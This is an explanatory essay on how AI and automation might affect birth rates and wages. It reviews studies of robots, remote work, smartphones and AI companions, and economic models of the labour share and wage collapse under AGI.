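Doepke and colleagues doubt that income itself explains the upturn. They emphasise how easy it is to combine a career with children, which depends on public childcare, flexible jobs, how much fathers help and whether people approve of working mothers. Well-paid women can also hire help. A lawyer can afford a nanny because the nanny earns much less than she does, so growth that doubles both their wages doesn't make nannies more affordable. Cheap machine labour could help here, because a machine that minds children wouldn't become more expensive as wages rose, though parents might not want to leave a baby with one.

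The upturn on the right-hand side of the U is also fairly small. The rich countries with the highest fertility had rates close to replacement, and one of them, the United States, has since dropped well below it. The women behind the upturn are mostly professionals with high earnings of their own, so we may learn little from their choices about people who live on a transfer and have no career.

### If schooling stops paying

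Becker's other cost, the investment in each child, could change even if parents' own wages don't. Doepke and colleagues set out a model in which parents choose the amount of schooling as well as the number of children. In the notation used so far, with time as the only fixed cost of a child, the number of children is

n = s(1 − γ) ÷ (κ − pθ/w)

Here *γ* is the return to schooling, *p* is the price of schooling, and *θ* is the skill a child has without schooling. If AI halves the return to schooling from 0.5 to 0.25, parents have less reason to pay for a long education and can afford more children. With *s* and *κ* as before and *pθ*/*w* at 0.03, births rise from 1.25 to about 1.9, while spending on each child's education falls from 9% of a full wage to 1%.

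Under the same formula, if AI tutors cut the price of schooling by 90% and skills keep their value, births fall from 1.25 to about 1.0, because parents get much more for what they spend on each child and so choose to have fewer. Births would rise if AI instead made skills worthless.

A few signs suggest that skills are losing value. According to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, unemployment among new US graduates reached 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points in three years, and AI may be partly responsible. The return to schooling depends on how graduates do compared with everyone else, so this figure alone doesn't show that the return has fallen. People deciding whether to have a baby today would also have to guess what a degree will be worth in the late 2040s.

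Parents might even spend more on schooling as good jobs become scarce. If only a few well-paid jobs remain and schooling determines who gets them, a family gains when its children outperform others, even if the skills they learn are nearly useless. In rich countries, the trade-off between having more children and educating each one better may now be weak. Doepke and colleagues report that recent studies there no longer detect it, partly because nearly all children stay in school for a long time whatever their parents choose.

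### Can anyone forecast the direction?

In *Fertility and the AI event horizon*, the economist Scott Sumner imagines billions of robots with human-level intelligence doing almost all the work while everyone lives like a billionaire. He says he has "absolutely no idea" what would happen to births. People might have even fewer children because they had so many entertaining things to do. Or technology might make pregnancy and childcare so much easier that large families became the centre of life for people without jobs.

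He uses China to show how badly such forecasts can go. Its birth rate was plunging before the country adopted the one-child policy in 1980. The rate then rose, and didn't return to its 1980 level until 1993. The next steep fall in births came only after the policy had ended. From the timing alone, the policy might appear to have been meant to encourage births.

In the small model, Sumner's two futures differ mainly in *s*, the share of full income that people want to spend on children, and in how much time a child takes. Nobody knows how to predict either for a world without work. In the model, though, if a household gets back all its lost pay, *s* would have to fall from 30% to below 10% for births to drop below their old level of 1.5. A household that gets back none of its lost pay would have to spend about 98% of its full income on children to have as many as before.

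The effect of cheap machine labour on births depends mostly on how the income it produces reaches people young enough to have children, and on whether they expect that income to last. A child is a commitment of about twenty years, so a couple would be wise to rely less on a payment that the next government could cancel than on the same income from shares they own.

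## What have robots, smartphones and AI companions done to births so far?

Machines have been replacing factory workers for decades, so researchers can compare births in places where this happened quickly with births in places where it happened slowly. Most of the evidence is about industrial robots, such as the arms that weld car bodies, because a trade body has counted them by country and industry since 1993.

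### Industrial robots

In the United States, robots seem to have changed the families children are born into more than the number of children. In *Robots, Marriageable Men, Family, and Fertility*, Anelli, Giuntella and Stella (2024) compared commuting zones, areas where people both live and work. They estimated each area's exposure to robots from its older mix of industries and from how fast those industries adopted robots in Europe. A town that had long built cars, for example, counts as exposed regardless of what happened there later. They used this estimate because a local slump might make firms automate and also make couples postpone having children, so a direct comparison of places with many robots and places with few would be misleading.

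In areas more exposed to robots, men's pay and employment fell relative to women's. Overall fertility didn't change, but births within marriage fell and births outside it rose. The working-paper version, Anelli, Giuntella and Stella (2021), covers 741 zones from 2005 to 2016. In that version, one standard deviation more exposure, roughly the gap between an average area and a highly exposed one, lowered marital fertility by 12% and raised nonmarital fertility by 15%, divorce by 9% and cohabitation by 10%. About six in ten American births were within marriage in those years, so the two changes in births nearly cancel out.

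In *Technological Change, Labour Markets and Family Behaviours in Sweden*, Matysiak, Andersson and Hardy (2026) followed individuals through Swedish population registers from 1994 to 2017. Unlike averages for a whole area, such data can show which people changed their plans. The researchers measured exposure as the number of robots each industry had added per worker since 1993, beyond what the industry's growth would explain. Among people with jobs, the effects were small. One standard deviation more exposure went with a 4% lower chance of becoming a father and a 1% lower chance of becoming a mother.

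The differences were larger among people who had left an industry that was adding robots and had no job. For each standard deviation increase in the robots their old industry had added, women were 10% less likely to have a first child and 11% less likely to have a third. Men were 9% less likely to have a first child, 6% less likely to marry and 5% more likely to divorce. People leave jobs for many reasons, including poor health, so robots may not account for all of this.

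Swedes without a degree had fewer children when robots spread through their industry, while graduates had as many as before or slightly more. Matysiak's earlier research on European regions, which the Swedish paper summarises, similarly found that robots lowered births in industrial, less educated or technologically backward regions, while births rose in prosperous, well-educated ones. In Sweden the gains and losses partly offset each other, and Matysiak and colleagues conclude that robots explain little of the country's fall in fertility from 1.98 children per woman in 2010 to 1.43 in 2024.

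Robots may also change when people have children. Costanzo (2025), in *Robots, jobs, and optimal fertility timing*, studied 59 regions in seven European countries between 2000 and 2021 and found that robots had no overall effect on women's average age at first birth. But as robots spread, women had their first child earlier in regions with many low-skilled or highly skilled women, and later in regions with many medium-skilled women. Total fertility stayed roughly the same. Costanzo attributes the differences in timing to robots taking over routine, medium-skilled jobs and increasing demand for low- and high-skilled work.

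His result for low-skilled regions doesn't fit well with the Swedish finding that less educated people had fewer children. Both could be true, since a region with many low-skilled women also contains other people, and an earlier first birth doesn't imply a larger family. But the two papers lead to different predictions about which workers will have fewer children because of automation.

These results also come from machines that mostly did not replace graduates or made them more productive. If AI replaces lawyers and programmers, it will affect the group whose births held up best, and the offsetting gains found in the robot studies may not appear.

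### Working from home

Some technology probably raises births. Video calls and shared documents let many parents work at home, which makes it easier to combine a job with caring for a small child. Davis, Aksoy and colleagues (2026), in *Work from Home and Fertility*, studied the link between working from home and births in three ways.

In a survey of 38 countries, couples in which both partners worked from home at least one day a week had 0.32 more children per woman than couples in which neither did. The difference was 0.47 in the United States. These comparisons adjust for age, jobs and similar factors, but part of the difference could arise because people who already have children look for home-based work.

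Davis and his co-authors also asked American workers how a lasting change in their ability to work from home would affect the number of children they planned to have. On average, women aged 20 to 39 said they would plan 0.15 more children if they gained the option to work from home, and 0.10 fewer if they lost it. But answers to hypothetical questions are weak evidence of what people will do, and people often have fewer children than they plan.

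The most convincing comparison is between occupations and states where home working became common after the pandemic and those where it did not. For women who were 25 to 40 in 2019, a rise of 10 percentage points in the share of job adverts offering home working was associated with a 4.5% rise in births over a year. If the relationship is causal, home working added 68,000 American births in 2024, which is just under 2% of all births that year, or about 0.03 children per woman.

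### The iPhone and American births

Phones might lower births without affecting anyone's pay, if people who spend their evenings on them meet fewer partners. The timing seems to fit. Yearly births per 1,000 American women aged 15 to 44 stayed between 65 and 70 from 1980 to 2007, the year the iPhone went on sale, then fell to 54 by 2024. Births kept falling even after the economy recovered from the recession that began in December 2007, which most economists had first blamed for the decline.

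*Is the iPhone Birth Control?* (Myers and Hooper, 2026) tests whether the iPhone affected births. From June 2007 to February 2011, Americans could only use an iPhone with an AT&T contract, and AT&T's network didn't reach everywhere. The study compares 914 counties where AT&T covered more than 90% of people with 1,399 where it covered less than 10%. To allow for pregnancy, it treats 2008 as the first year in which the phone could affect births.

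Teenage births fell by 26% between 2007 and 2011 in the covered counties and by 14% in the others. But covered counties were much more urban and had higher incomes, so births might have fallen faster there anyway. Myers and Hooper gave more weight to the uncovered counties that most resembled covered ones, first by matching race, urban population and voting, and then separately by matching the trend in births before the iPhone. The table gives the range from both methods. Its last column shows a check on births in 2008 and 2009 in counties that had Verizon's network but not AT&T's. Those babies were conceived before Verizon sold any iPhones or Android phones, so Verizon coverage should have no effect if the design works.

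| Age of mother | Estimated fall due to the iPhone | Apparent fall with Verizon only |
|---|---|---|
| 15–19 | 4.5–8.0% | none |
| 20–24 | 3.2–6.6% | none |
| 25–39 | 1.0–3.6% | about 3–5% |
| 40–44 | 2.5–6.4% | about 3%, not statistically significant |

The design passes this test for women under 25 but fails it for women aged 25 to 39. In the older group, a network that didn't yet offer iPhones or Android phones appears to lower births at least as much as the iPhone did. The same check on Sprint, another carrier, shows no significant effect on teenagers but a significant fall in births of about 3% at ages 20 to 24. Myers and Hooper call the carrier tests null in their abstract, but they report these failures in an appendix and advise caution about the older ages.

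In another check, they pretended that the iPhone had arrived in 2003, 2004, 2005 or 2006. Matching on earlier birth trends mostly gave effects near zero, as it should. Matching on county characteristics did badly, because the largest false effect was bigger than the actual estimate for 2008 in five of the six age groups.

Sprint and Verizon began selling Android phones in late 2009, so births in 2011 provide a further test. Among women under 25, births were about 8% lower in Sprint's counties, which supports the view that smartphones affect births. But births didn't fall significantly in either age group in Verizon's counties, even though Verizon advertised its Android phone with a campaign costing roughly $100 million.

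### How much of the decline is it?

Myers and Hooper attribute 33–52% of the decline in the general fertility rate between 2007 and 2011 to the iPhone, or 2.1 to 3.2 of the 6.2 births per 1,000 women by which the rate fell. For women under 30 alone, the share is only 20–35%. The overall share is higher because it includes births that women over 30 would supposedly have had without the iPhone. The birth rate of these older women rose by 0.7%, but according to their model it would otherwise have risen by around 4%. The overall estimate therefore relies partly on the ages at which the Verizon test failed.

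It also covers only four years, which is too short to distinguish women who had fewer children from women who had them later. If the effect lasted through 30 childbearing years, 2.1 to 3.2 fewer births per 1,000 women a year would mean about 0.06 to 0.10 fewer children per woman, or between a seventh and a fifth of the whole decline up to 2024. Later phones may have had a larger effect, but this design can't measure it because other carriers sold the iPhone after 2011.

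Critics doubt that so few phones could have had such a large effect. *my take on that iphone fertility paper* (2026) quotes the economist Tyler Cowen's estimate that 5.5% of adults had an iPhone in 2010. Myers and Hooper reply that a phone can also affect people who don't own one, for example if their friends stop holding parties. They calculate that about 15% of people in their early twenties in covered counties owned an iPhone in 2011, so if couples matched at random, 27% of them would include at least one owner. Births among those couples would have to be 14–37% lower to explain the overall fall. But people with expensive phones probably tend to date each other. If owners only paired with owners, the required fall would be about 25–67%.

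The timing is also hard to reconcile with an iPhone effect. The method that matches birth trends shows a sizeable drop in teenage births in 2008, but nearly a quarter of the babies born that year were conceived before the phone went on sale, and few teenagers could afford its price of $499 plus a two-year contract. Dowd (2026) points out in *Did the iPhone Cause the Baby Bust?* that the App Store didn't open until July 2008 and Instagram didn't launch until October 2010.

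Dowd's main worry is the recession. The housing crash hit cities especially hard, and the counties AT&T covered were mostly urban. Myers and Hooper adjust for unemployment, incomes and house prices, but the same job losses might reduce births more in a city than in the countryside. Matching counties on their characteristics also leaves few good comparisons, because the uncovered counties carry only as much information as 77 equally weighted ones would. Dowd proposes checking whether AT&T coverage also predicts foreclosures, which the iPhone can't have caused. If it does, the design is probably picking up effects of the recession.

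Contraception is another rival explanation. The sociologist Sarah Hayford told CNN, in McPhillips's *Smartphones arrived just before the US fertility rate plunged*, that young American women gained much better access to IUDs and injections in the same years. National surveys cited by Myers and Hooper fit this explanation fairly well. The share of teenage girls who had had sex in the past month barely changed between 2002 and 2017–2019, while the share using contraception rose from 84% to 94%. Phones may have helped teenagers learn about contraception, but in that case the fall in births wouldn't mean that fewer teenagers were meeting.

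The iPhone may have lowered teenage births a little, but this evidence doesn't justify attributing a third to a half of the national decline to it.

### A tipping point among teenagers

*The Collapse of Teen Fertility in the Digital Era* (Hudson and Moscoso Boedo, 2026) covers 128 countries, so its case depends less on one phone company. It found that teenage births began falling faster around the time smartphones and mobile networks spread. Australia had the same break, even though it had no recession in 2008–2009. In England and Wales, where contraception is free, conceptions among under-18s fell by 1.3% a year before 2007 and by 8.9% a year afterwards. Births to women over 25 showed no similar break relative to each country's overall birth trend.

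They explain this with a model in which teenagers want to be wherever their friends are. Let *m* be the share of teenagers who socialise by phone. For each teenager, the two options are worth

going out = α(1 − m) + θ

phone = β + δm − p

Here *θ* is how much that teenager enjoys company, *p* is the price of a phone, *β* is how useful a phone is by itself, and *α* and *δ* measure how much friends add to each option. As phones get cheaper, a few teenagers switch to them, which makes going out less fun for everyone else, and eventually the rest follow. In Hudson and Moscoso Boedo's illustrative example, the share on phones rises from 1% to 11% as the price falls from 2 to about 1.46, then jumps to nearly 100%.

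The model shows how a gradual fall in prices could cause a sudden change in behaviour, but it doesn't make the iPhone estimate more credible. In the model, phones have little effect while few people own them, and after the jump almost everyone has one. But in 2011, about one in eight Americans in their early twenties had an iPhone. Hudson and Moscoso Boedo think ordinary mobile phones had already brought American teenagers close to the tipping point by 2006.

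For the United States, one paper relies on hilly terrain making networks expensive to build, and concludes that better coverage lowered teenage births. The same method implies that 10 percentage points more 4G coverage leads to 2.7 to 4.0 more teenage suicides per 100,000. Going from half to full coverage would then add 13.5 to 20 suicides per 100,000, while the actual average rate was 13.9. An effect that large suggests the method also picks up other differences between hilly and flat counties.

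Even a real effect on teenage births has limited consequences for population. The entire fall in American teenage births between 2007 and 2011, whatever caused it, lowered the total fertility rate by about 0.05 children per woman, and some of the women who did not give birth as teenagers will have had children later.

### AI companions and fear of losing work

No published study appears to link births to AI companions, which are chatbots that people use as friends or romantic partners. There is also no good evidence yet on whether they stop people from finding human partners. A survey showing that users are often single wouldn't establish this, because lonely or single people may be more likely to use chatbots this way. The iPhone method of comparing counties with and without coverage is hard to repeat, because companion apps are available to everyone with an internet connection.

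Suppose, for a rough calculation, that a tenth of young men and a tenth of young women gave up human partners entirely for AI companions. If everyone else still found each other, births would fall by about 10%, taking the American fertility rate from 1.57 to 1.41 births per woman. If the others missed chances to pair up because they pursued people who weren't interested, the fall could reach 19%. Someone who talks to a chatbot on evenings they would have spent alone anyway has no effect on births in this calculation, and a shy user who gains confidence from it might even raise them.

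Research is also missing on whether fear of losing a job to AI changes people's plans to have children. Costanzo comes closest, with a model that uses survey answers about how many jobs people expect automation to destroy and create. In his simulations, uncertainty about work hardly affected when women had their first child, while changes in how much a career break would cost them had a much larger effect. His model concerns robots and the timing of births, so it offers little evidence about people who expect their whole profession to disappear. Researchers could easily adapt Davis and colleagues' survey by asking workers how many children they plan to have, then asking again on the assumption that AI will probably take over their job within five years.

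### Money or couples?

Technology could reduce births by making people poorer or less secure, or by making it harder for them to form couples. The evidence that income affects births is stronger, partly because researchers can observe sudden changes in income that have little to do with people's family plans. Anelli and colleagues describe research on the American fracking boom, which raised less educated men's incomes. Births rose in the affected areas, although marriage patterns didn't change. Myers and Hooper cite a review of about two dozen studies in which child benefits worth 10% of household income raised births by 0.5–4.1%, partly because people had children sooner.

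Those effects are modest. A 4.1% rise would take the American fertility rate from 1.57 to 1.63. They also come from fairly small changes in income, and nobody has observed births in a rich society where most people's wages have collapsed.

Couples are harder to study because money affects them too. When robots reduced men's pay relative to women's, marriages became less stable but total births stayed the same, so weaker marriages don't always mean fewer children. The iPhone results don't clearly support the couples explanation either. The estimated fall in births was about 4% for both married and unmarried women, and as large for later births as for first ones. If phones reduced births mainly by keeping strangers from meeting, married women should have been much less affected.

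That doesn't rule out a larger effect from current phones or future AI companions. Among American women aged 25 to 29, the share who had had sex in the past month fell from 75% in 2002 to 61% in 2017–2019. Economists have also found no standard economic explanation for the fall in births since 2007. Phones could account for some of the unexplained decline, but so could anything else that changed in those years.

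## Would an economy that can run on machines still need people?

Low birth rates worry governments largely because people still do most of the work. Restrepo has worked out how that could change and what would then happen to wages.

He treats the economy as a long list of types of work, such as growing wheat, treating patients and writing songs. People can do each type, and so can computers once someone has worked out how. The amount of each type that gets done is

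work done = human work + (compute used ÷ α)

where *α* is the compute needed to replicate one unit of human work of that type. If nobody knows how to automate a job, its *α* is infinite and no amount of compute helps. AGI means that *α* is finite for every job. This includes physical jobs, because computers can control machinery. Restrepo also assumes that compute keeps growing without limit.

AGI doesn't necessarily automate every job, since some may take so much compute that a person does them more cheaply. Whether machines take over a job depends on how much the rest of the economy needs that work. Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if output can't keep growing unless there is ever more of that work or its value rises without limit. Producing energy, growing food, doing science and keeping order are probably bottlenecks. Work is supplementary if the economy can keep growing while the amount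 of that work stays fixed and its price stays within bounds. Restrepo's examples include crafts, hospitality, design and the work of judges, and he suspects academic economics is supplementary too.

### Why comparative advantage doesn't save the essential jobs

Economists have a standard reason, called comparative advantage, to expect people to keep some of the essential work. Two centuries ago, David Ricardo showed that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything, as long as each concentrates on what it is relatively good at. By the same logic, even if AI systems are better than people at every job, people should still keep the jobs where the machines' lead is smallest.

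Restrepo argues that growth can't depend on human work forever, because compute eventually goes into every bottleneck. Suppose machines produce all the energy, people do all the nursing, and the economy can't grow without more of both. Compute increases every year, but the number of nurses doesn't. Before long, some compute goes into nursing, because more of it would add a great deal there and almost nothing in energy production.

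Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage allows machines to do the same work as people, because it doesn't require both trading countries to specialise. If one country is much larger than the other, it makes both goods, and its costs determine their relative price. Similarly, people may go on nursing alongside machines, but only supplementary work, which the economy can grow without, can stay exclusively human.

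### From a product to a sum

A toy economy that makes houses shows how this affects output. Houses need both design and construction, and the number built is √(design × construction). The economy has 100 workers and, once machines arrive, 10,000 units of compute, each of which can replace one worker at any job machines can do.

| | Houses | Wage | Labour share | Output lost if half the people disappear |
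|---|---|---|---|---|
| No machines | 50 | 0.5 | 100% | 50% |
| Machines design, people build | 1,000 | 5 | 50% | 29% |
| Machines can do both | 5,050 | 0.5 | 1% | 0.5% |

While machines can only design, output is the square root of compute multiplied by people, or √(10,000 × 100) = 1,000. Builders are well paid because they are scarce and have plenty of designs to work from. Once machines can build as well, compute moves into construction until design and construction each have half of the 10,100 units of people and compute, so output is 10,100 ÷ 2 = 5,050. The contributions of people and compute now add up instead of multiplying, so if half the people disappear, the economy loses only what they were making themselves.

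Restrepo proves that this happens however the different types of work combine, provided that doubling all inputs doubles output. If every job is a bottleneck, then in the long run

output = A × (compute + people × c)

Here *c* is the compute it takes to replace one person in the job where they are hardest to replace, and *A* is the output from one more unit of compute. Any supplementary work that people still do adds another term, which is always smaller than the value of the compute needed to replicate that work.

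### Why anyone would still get paid

In this economy, hiring a person frees *c* units of compute for other work, so the wage is *A* × *c*. Comparative advantage still helps people. If replacing a builder took four units of compute and replacing a designer took one, people would all become builders and earn 1 each instead of 0.5. People in supplementary jobs earn less than it would cost to automate those jobs, because otherwise someone would automate them. Their pay can't grow as fast as the economy, even though their jobs may be secure.

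Restrepo also proves that total wages can't fall below what they were before compute existed. Suppose a small but representative group of workers moved to a zone without AI and went back to producing the old way. If they produced more there than they currently earn, the move would raise total output. But a competitive economy already produces as much as it can, so their current wages must be at least as high as the old ones.

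This guarantee is weaker than it sounds because Restrepo starts from an economy with no compute and no automated jobs, like the first row of the table. Today's economy is more like the second row, where wages already benefit from machines that still require human workers. In the toy economy, wages fall by 90% once machines can build, and the guarantee still holds. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, a published response to Restrepo, also consider it unclear whether workers would gain from a move from partial to full automation. They add that wages have fallen in the past when automation mainly took over workers' most expert tasks.

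Restrepo's own account of the transition includes falls in wages. If people know how to automate a job but are short of compute, machines take over gradually and total wages rise throughout. If compute is plentiful but nobody yet knows how to automate the job, a breakthrough can cut wages suddenly. In that case, workers always lose when machines learn the last job those workers can do.

### When wages rise and then collapse

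Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, follow wages year by year through the transition. They break jobs into very small tasks and rank them by how much computation a machine needs to do them. As computing improves, machines can do increasingly complex tasks. There will always be some tasks that only people can do if human tasks have no maximum complexity, but if they do have one, perhaps because the brain's capacity is finite, machines eventually do everything.

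| Scenario | How fast machines take over tasks | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks a year, never all | Grow by about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | All within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse |
| Aggressive AGI | All within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many within a few years, but some always remain | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

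In both AGI scenarios, wages collapse before machines can do everything. People crowd into the remaining tasks until there are too many workers for them, and some have to compete directly with machines. From then on, a worker earns only what a machine would. If there are *K* machines for every worker, wages collapse when machines can do a share *K* ÷ (1 + *K*) of all tasks. Korinek and Suh's simulations start with 4.6 machines per worker, which puts the threshold at 82%. Building more machines raises the threshold, so wages depend on whether investment keeps up with automation. In the fourth scenario, wages recover because investment catches up.

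Wages also depend on how fast automation proceeds. With Korinek and Suh's parameters, if machines take over a constant percentage of the remaining tasks each year and never run out of them, wages grow at twice that percentage as long as the percentage is below 9%. Between 9% and 18%, faster automation means slower wage growth, and above 18% wages fall to what a machine earns and stay there.

Their paper states that labour's share of income approaches 100% in the middle range, but this must be a mistake. At 15%, their formulas give annual growth of 6% for wages and 18% for output, so labour's share falls towards zero while wages keep rising.

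Restrepo's result and the wage collapse differ mostly in what they compare the final wage with. Both papers assume that machines can eventually do every job. In Korinek and Suh's simulations, the parameters imply that the wage starts at 1.40 and falls 64%, to 0.5, after full automation. The wage with no automation would also be 0.5, so Restrepo's guarantee still holds, because it compares full automation with no automation. Korinek and Suh start from an economy where machines already do 61% of tasks and people are scarce in the others, which is the more useful comparison for anyone working today.

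The size of the fall in wages is much less certain. Korinek and Suh assume that one machine replaces one worker equally well in every automated task, so people gain nothing from comparative advantage. The simulations also leave out other technical progress. If AI sped up research enough to make the whole economy 2.8 times as productive, wages would return to 1.40.

Natural resources could have the opposite effect. If a tenth of all income goes to something in fixed supply, such as minerals, wages peak after about 10 years even in the business-as-usual scenario, and after about 25 years people are no longer scarcer than machines. Restrepo accepts that his guarantee can fail in this case, because workers in the zone without AI would have to compete with the AI economy for land and materials. He thinks the damage would be limited, partly because AI would help expand the supply of energy and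 usable land.

### How small could the labour share get?

In Restrepo's formula, the part of output that goes to workers can't exceed

people × c ÷ (compute + people × c)

To get a sense of scale, he uses the processing speed of the human brain for *c*, which researchers have estimated at 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second. Eight billion people could then perform about 10^26 to 10^28 operations a second. This overstates the labour supply because it counts every baby and pensioner as a full-time worker.

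| Total compute (operations a second) | Maximum labour share, brain at 10^16 | Maximum labour share, brain at 10^18 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10^22 | 99.95% | 99.9995% |
| 10^26 | 44% | 99% |
| 10^28 | 0.8% | 44% |
| 10^30 | 0.008% | 0.8% |

With computing power of 10^30 operations a second, labour would receive at most about 0.8% of income, and losing half of humanity would cut output by at most about 0.4%. In an economy where people and machines make each other more productive and labour's share is 60%, losing half the workers would immediately cut output by about a third. Restrepo's paper *We Won't be Missed* takes its title from this contrast.

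The first row shows roughly where the world stood at the end of 2025. According to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, chipmakers had by then sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million Nvidia H100s, a widely used chip. Perhaps 16 million were running. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* puts the H100's peak speed at 1,979 trillion operations a second, so all 20 million could perform about 4 × 10^22 operations a second. The low estimate for humanity's brains is 2,000 times that total, and the high estimate is 200,000 times.

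At this level, the bound does not meaningfully limit the labour share. Compute would have to grow about 1,300-fold for the bound to fall even to 60%, or 130,000-fold with the high brain estimate. The compute total is imprecise because it uses rated chip speeds and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* covers only the largest chip designers, but these errors are small compared with a factor of 2,000. The formula also assumes that machines can already do every bottleneck job.

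But compute rose 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. That growth would put the total near 10^23 at the end of 2026. If that pace continued, compute would match the low estimate of humanity's brainpower in about 7 years and the high one in about 12, and it would reach 10^30 in about 17.

Electricity alone makes that last date doubtful, because chips would have to become vastly more efficient to meet it. OpenAI's data centres used 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 to run the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, or roughly 1.1 kilowatts each. At that efficiency, matching the low brain estimate would take about 13 times the world's present electricity output, and 10^30 operations a second would take about three times as much power as all the sunlight that reaches Earth.

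Thompson and colleagues doubt that chips can keep improving that fast. They point out that microprocessor performance rose by 52% a year between 1994 and 2003 but by only 4% a year between 2015 and 2018. AI chips have improved faster, but much of the recent growth in compute has come from higher spending. Epoch AI estimates that the largest cloud companies have increased their investment by about 70% a year, while chips have become only about 30% more cost-effective each year. Total spending on AI chips and data centres is already approaching 1% of world output. If spending levelled off and compute grew by 30% a year, it would take about 25 years to match the low brain estimate and about 60 to reach 10^30.

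Slow growth in compute might be good for workers, because total wages rise throughout the transition Restrepo describes if compute is the constraint. Compute seems to be scarce for now, since the hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026. But Thompson and colleagues expect a lack of compute to delay automation in some jobs and a lack of know-how to delay it in others.

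The most uncertain number is *c*. Nobody knows whether replacing a person takes as much computation as a brain performs. It could take much less. Thompson and colleagues report that better algorithms improved language models between 2014 and 2023 as much as a 22,000-fold increase in training compute would have, and further such progress would lower the labour share even without new chips. It could also take much more, because AI still costs far more than people for many tasks. If replacing someone took a thousand times the high brain estimate, labour could still receive up to 89% of income when compute reached 10^30.

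### Goods that people want from people

For some work, *c* may not exist. Thompson and colleagues give the example of professional athletes. Spectators pay to watch human struggle and achievement, so it's hard to say how much compute would be equivalent to a footballer.

Restrepo replies that enough compute can make up for a missing human touch. He imagines an AI therapist that knows its patient perfectly and never gets tired, and doubts that many people would insist on a human one. That is plausible for therapy and medicine, where patients mainly want to get better. It is less convincing for sport, since people still watch sprinting even though cars have been faster than sprinters for more than a century.

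Such work needn't hold back growth, as long as the economy can keep expanding by producing more of other things. But if people spend enough on it, it could keep the labour share high. The economist Philip Trammell examines this possibility in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). He supposes that a person's well-being is

10(1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L)

where *K* is the amount of machine-made goods they consume and *L* is the amount of human-made goods. Machine-made goods can add up to 10 points and human-made goods only 1, so these people don't care much for the human touch. Now hold *L* at 1 and let machines produce more and more. When *K* is 1, people spend 9% of their money on human-made goods. When it is 5, they spend 52%, and when it is 10, they spend 99%. By then they have so much of everything machines can make that more of it is worth almost nothing to them, while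 a concert is as enjoyable as ever.

In general, labour gains if each doubling of machine-made goods cuts the value of one more unit by over half while human-made goods keep their value. More simply, the elasticity of substitution between the two kinds of goods has to be below 1. Trammell notes that arts, entertainment and recreation make up 1.1% of the American economy, and wages in that sector make up less than 0.6%. Suppose, then, that 1% of spending now goes on goods that people want from people, that all of this money goes to workers, and that machine-made goods become a thousand times more plentiful relative to human-made ones. For an elasticity *σ*,

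machine-made spending ÷ human-made spending = 99 × 1,000^((σ − 1)/σ)

| Elasticity of substitution | Share of spending on human-made goods |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 91% |
| 0.6 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 5% |
| 1 | 1% |
| 2 | 0.03% |

To keep the labour share at 60%, the elasticity would have to be about 0.58. The requirement is less strict if people want humans in more roles. Korinek and Suh mention priests and judges, whose jobs a society might reserve for people even when machines could do them. If such work made up 10% of spending at the start, an elasticity of 0.8 would raise that share to 38%.

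Trammell points out that machines could build more machines without any help while consumers still wanted human musicians. Most growth models leave out this possibility because they combine everything the economy makes into a single good called output. In these models, labour stays important only if people are needed both to make machines and to entertain each other.

He nevertheless expects the labour share to approach zero eventually, partly because human-made goods take time to enjoy. A concert takes up an evening, and if machines offer far better ways to spend that evening, people might turn down even a free ticket. Human-made goods would then lose their value however scarce they were.

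Another is that people keep inventing new things to want. In Mongolia in the year 1000, an economist could have argued that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts and spend the rest of their money on songs. Instead, people invented cars and smartphones, which no number of yurts could replace. Americans drink far more soda now than in 1940, but the share of the market held by Coca-Cola's original drink has fallen from more than half to less than a fifth because companies kept launching new drinks. AI systems that can invent products would presumably speed this up.

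Like human-made goods, natural beaches and minerals stay scarce, and mining alone is slightly larger than the American arts and entertainment sector. In lawsuits, wars and advertising, each side wants more than its rival has, so spending doesn't necessarily fall as supply grows. Some people may also never feel they have enough. A philanthropist who always wants to help one more being, or someone who wants to live another thousand years, could keep finding uses for more machines. If such people also save more than others, they would end up with much of the wealth.

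Trammell cites research by Hubmer that shows these forces in the United States. Rich Americans spend more of their budgets on labour-intensive goods than poor Americans do, and machines have become cheaper relative to consumer goods. Both should have raised labour's share of income as the country grew richer, but it fell because new technology kept creating more uses for machines.

Trammell's historical examples are less convincing. Cars and smartphones took enormous amounts of human work to make, so their success is weak evidence of what happens when new products need none. A preference for human company may also be stronger than loyalty to a soft drink. Since the 1990s, computers have played chess better than any person, yet people still pay more to watch humans play than machines, as he acknowledges. But chess is a tiny industry, and it hasn't had to compete with the entertainment that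 far more capable AI might create.

Even a high labour share might not help most workers. One footballer can entertain a billion people, so if people mainly want human stars, a few stars could earn nearly all the wages. One-to-one work such as caring, teaching or companionship would spread wages much more widely. If everyone bought two hours a day of someone else's time, the average person would have two hours of paid work a day. That would be true with one billion people or eight billion, because a smaller population has fewer customers as well as fewer workers.

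## Does a shrinking workforce protect workers or speed up their replacement?

Suppose a nursing home pays each of its night staff $40,000 a year, and a machine that could do the whole job would cost $55,000 a year. If few young people are looking for work, the staff can ask for $45,000 or even $50,000. If they ask for $56,000, the home switches to the machine. A labor shortage raises pay only up to the cost of a replacement, and it also gives engineers a reason to develop a cheaper one. Once the machine costs $20,000 a year, a shortage of applicants no longer helps the night staff.

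### Seventy years of smaller generations

Ageing countries automate more. *Demographics and Automation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2021) found that a shortage of middle-aged workers, who specialise in manual production, leads to more robots. Age alone accounts for 35% of the variation between countries in robot adoption, according to MIT News. The paper also found a stronger response in industries that relied more on middle-aged workers, which makes it less likely that the correlation arises simply because old countries like Germany and Japan make a lot of cars. In the industries that were easiest to automate, productivity rose and the labour share fell relative to other industries.

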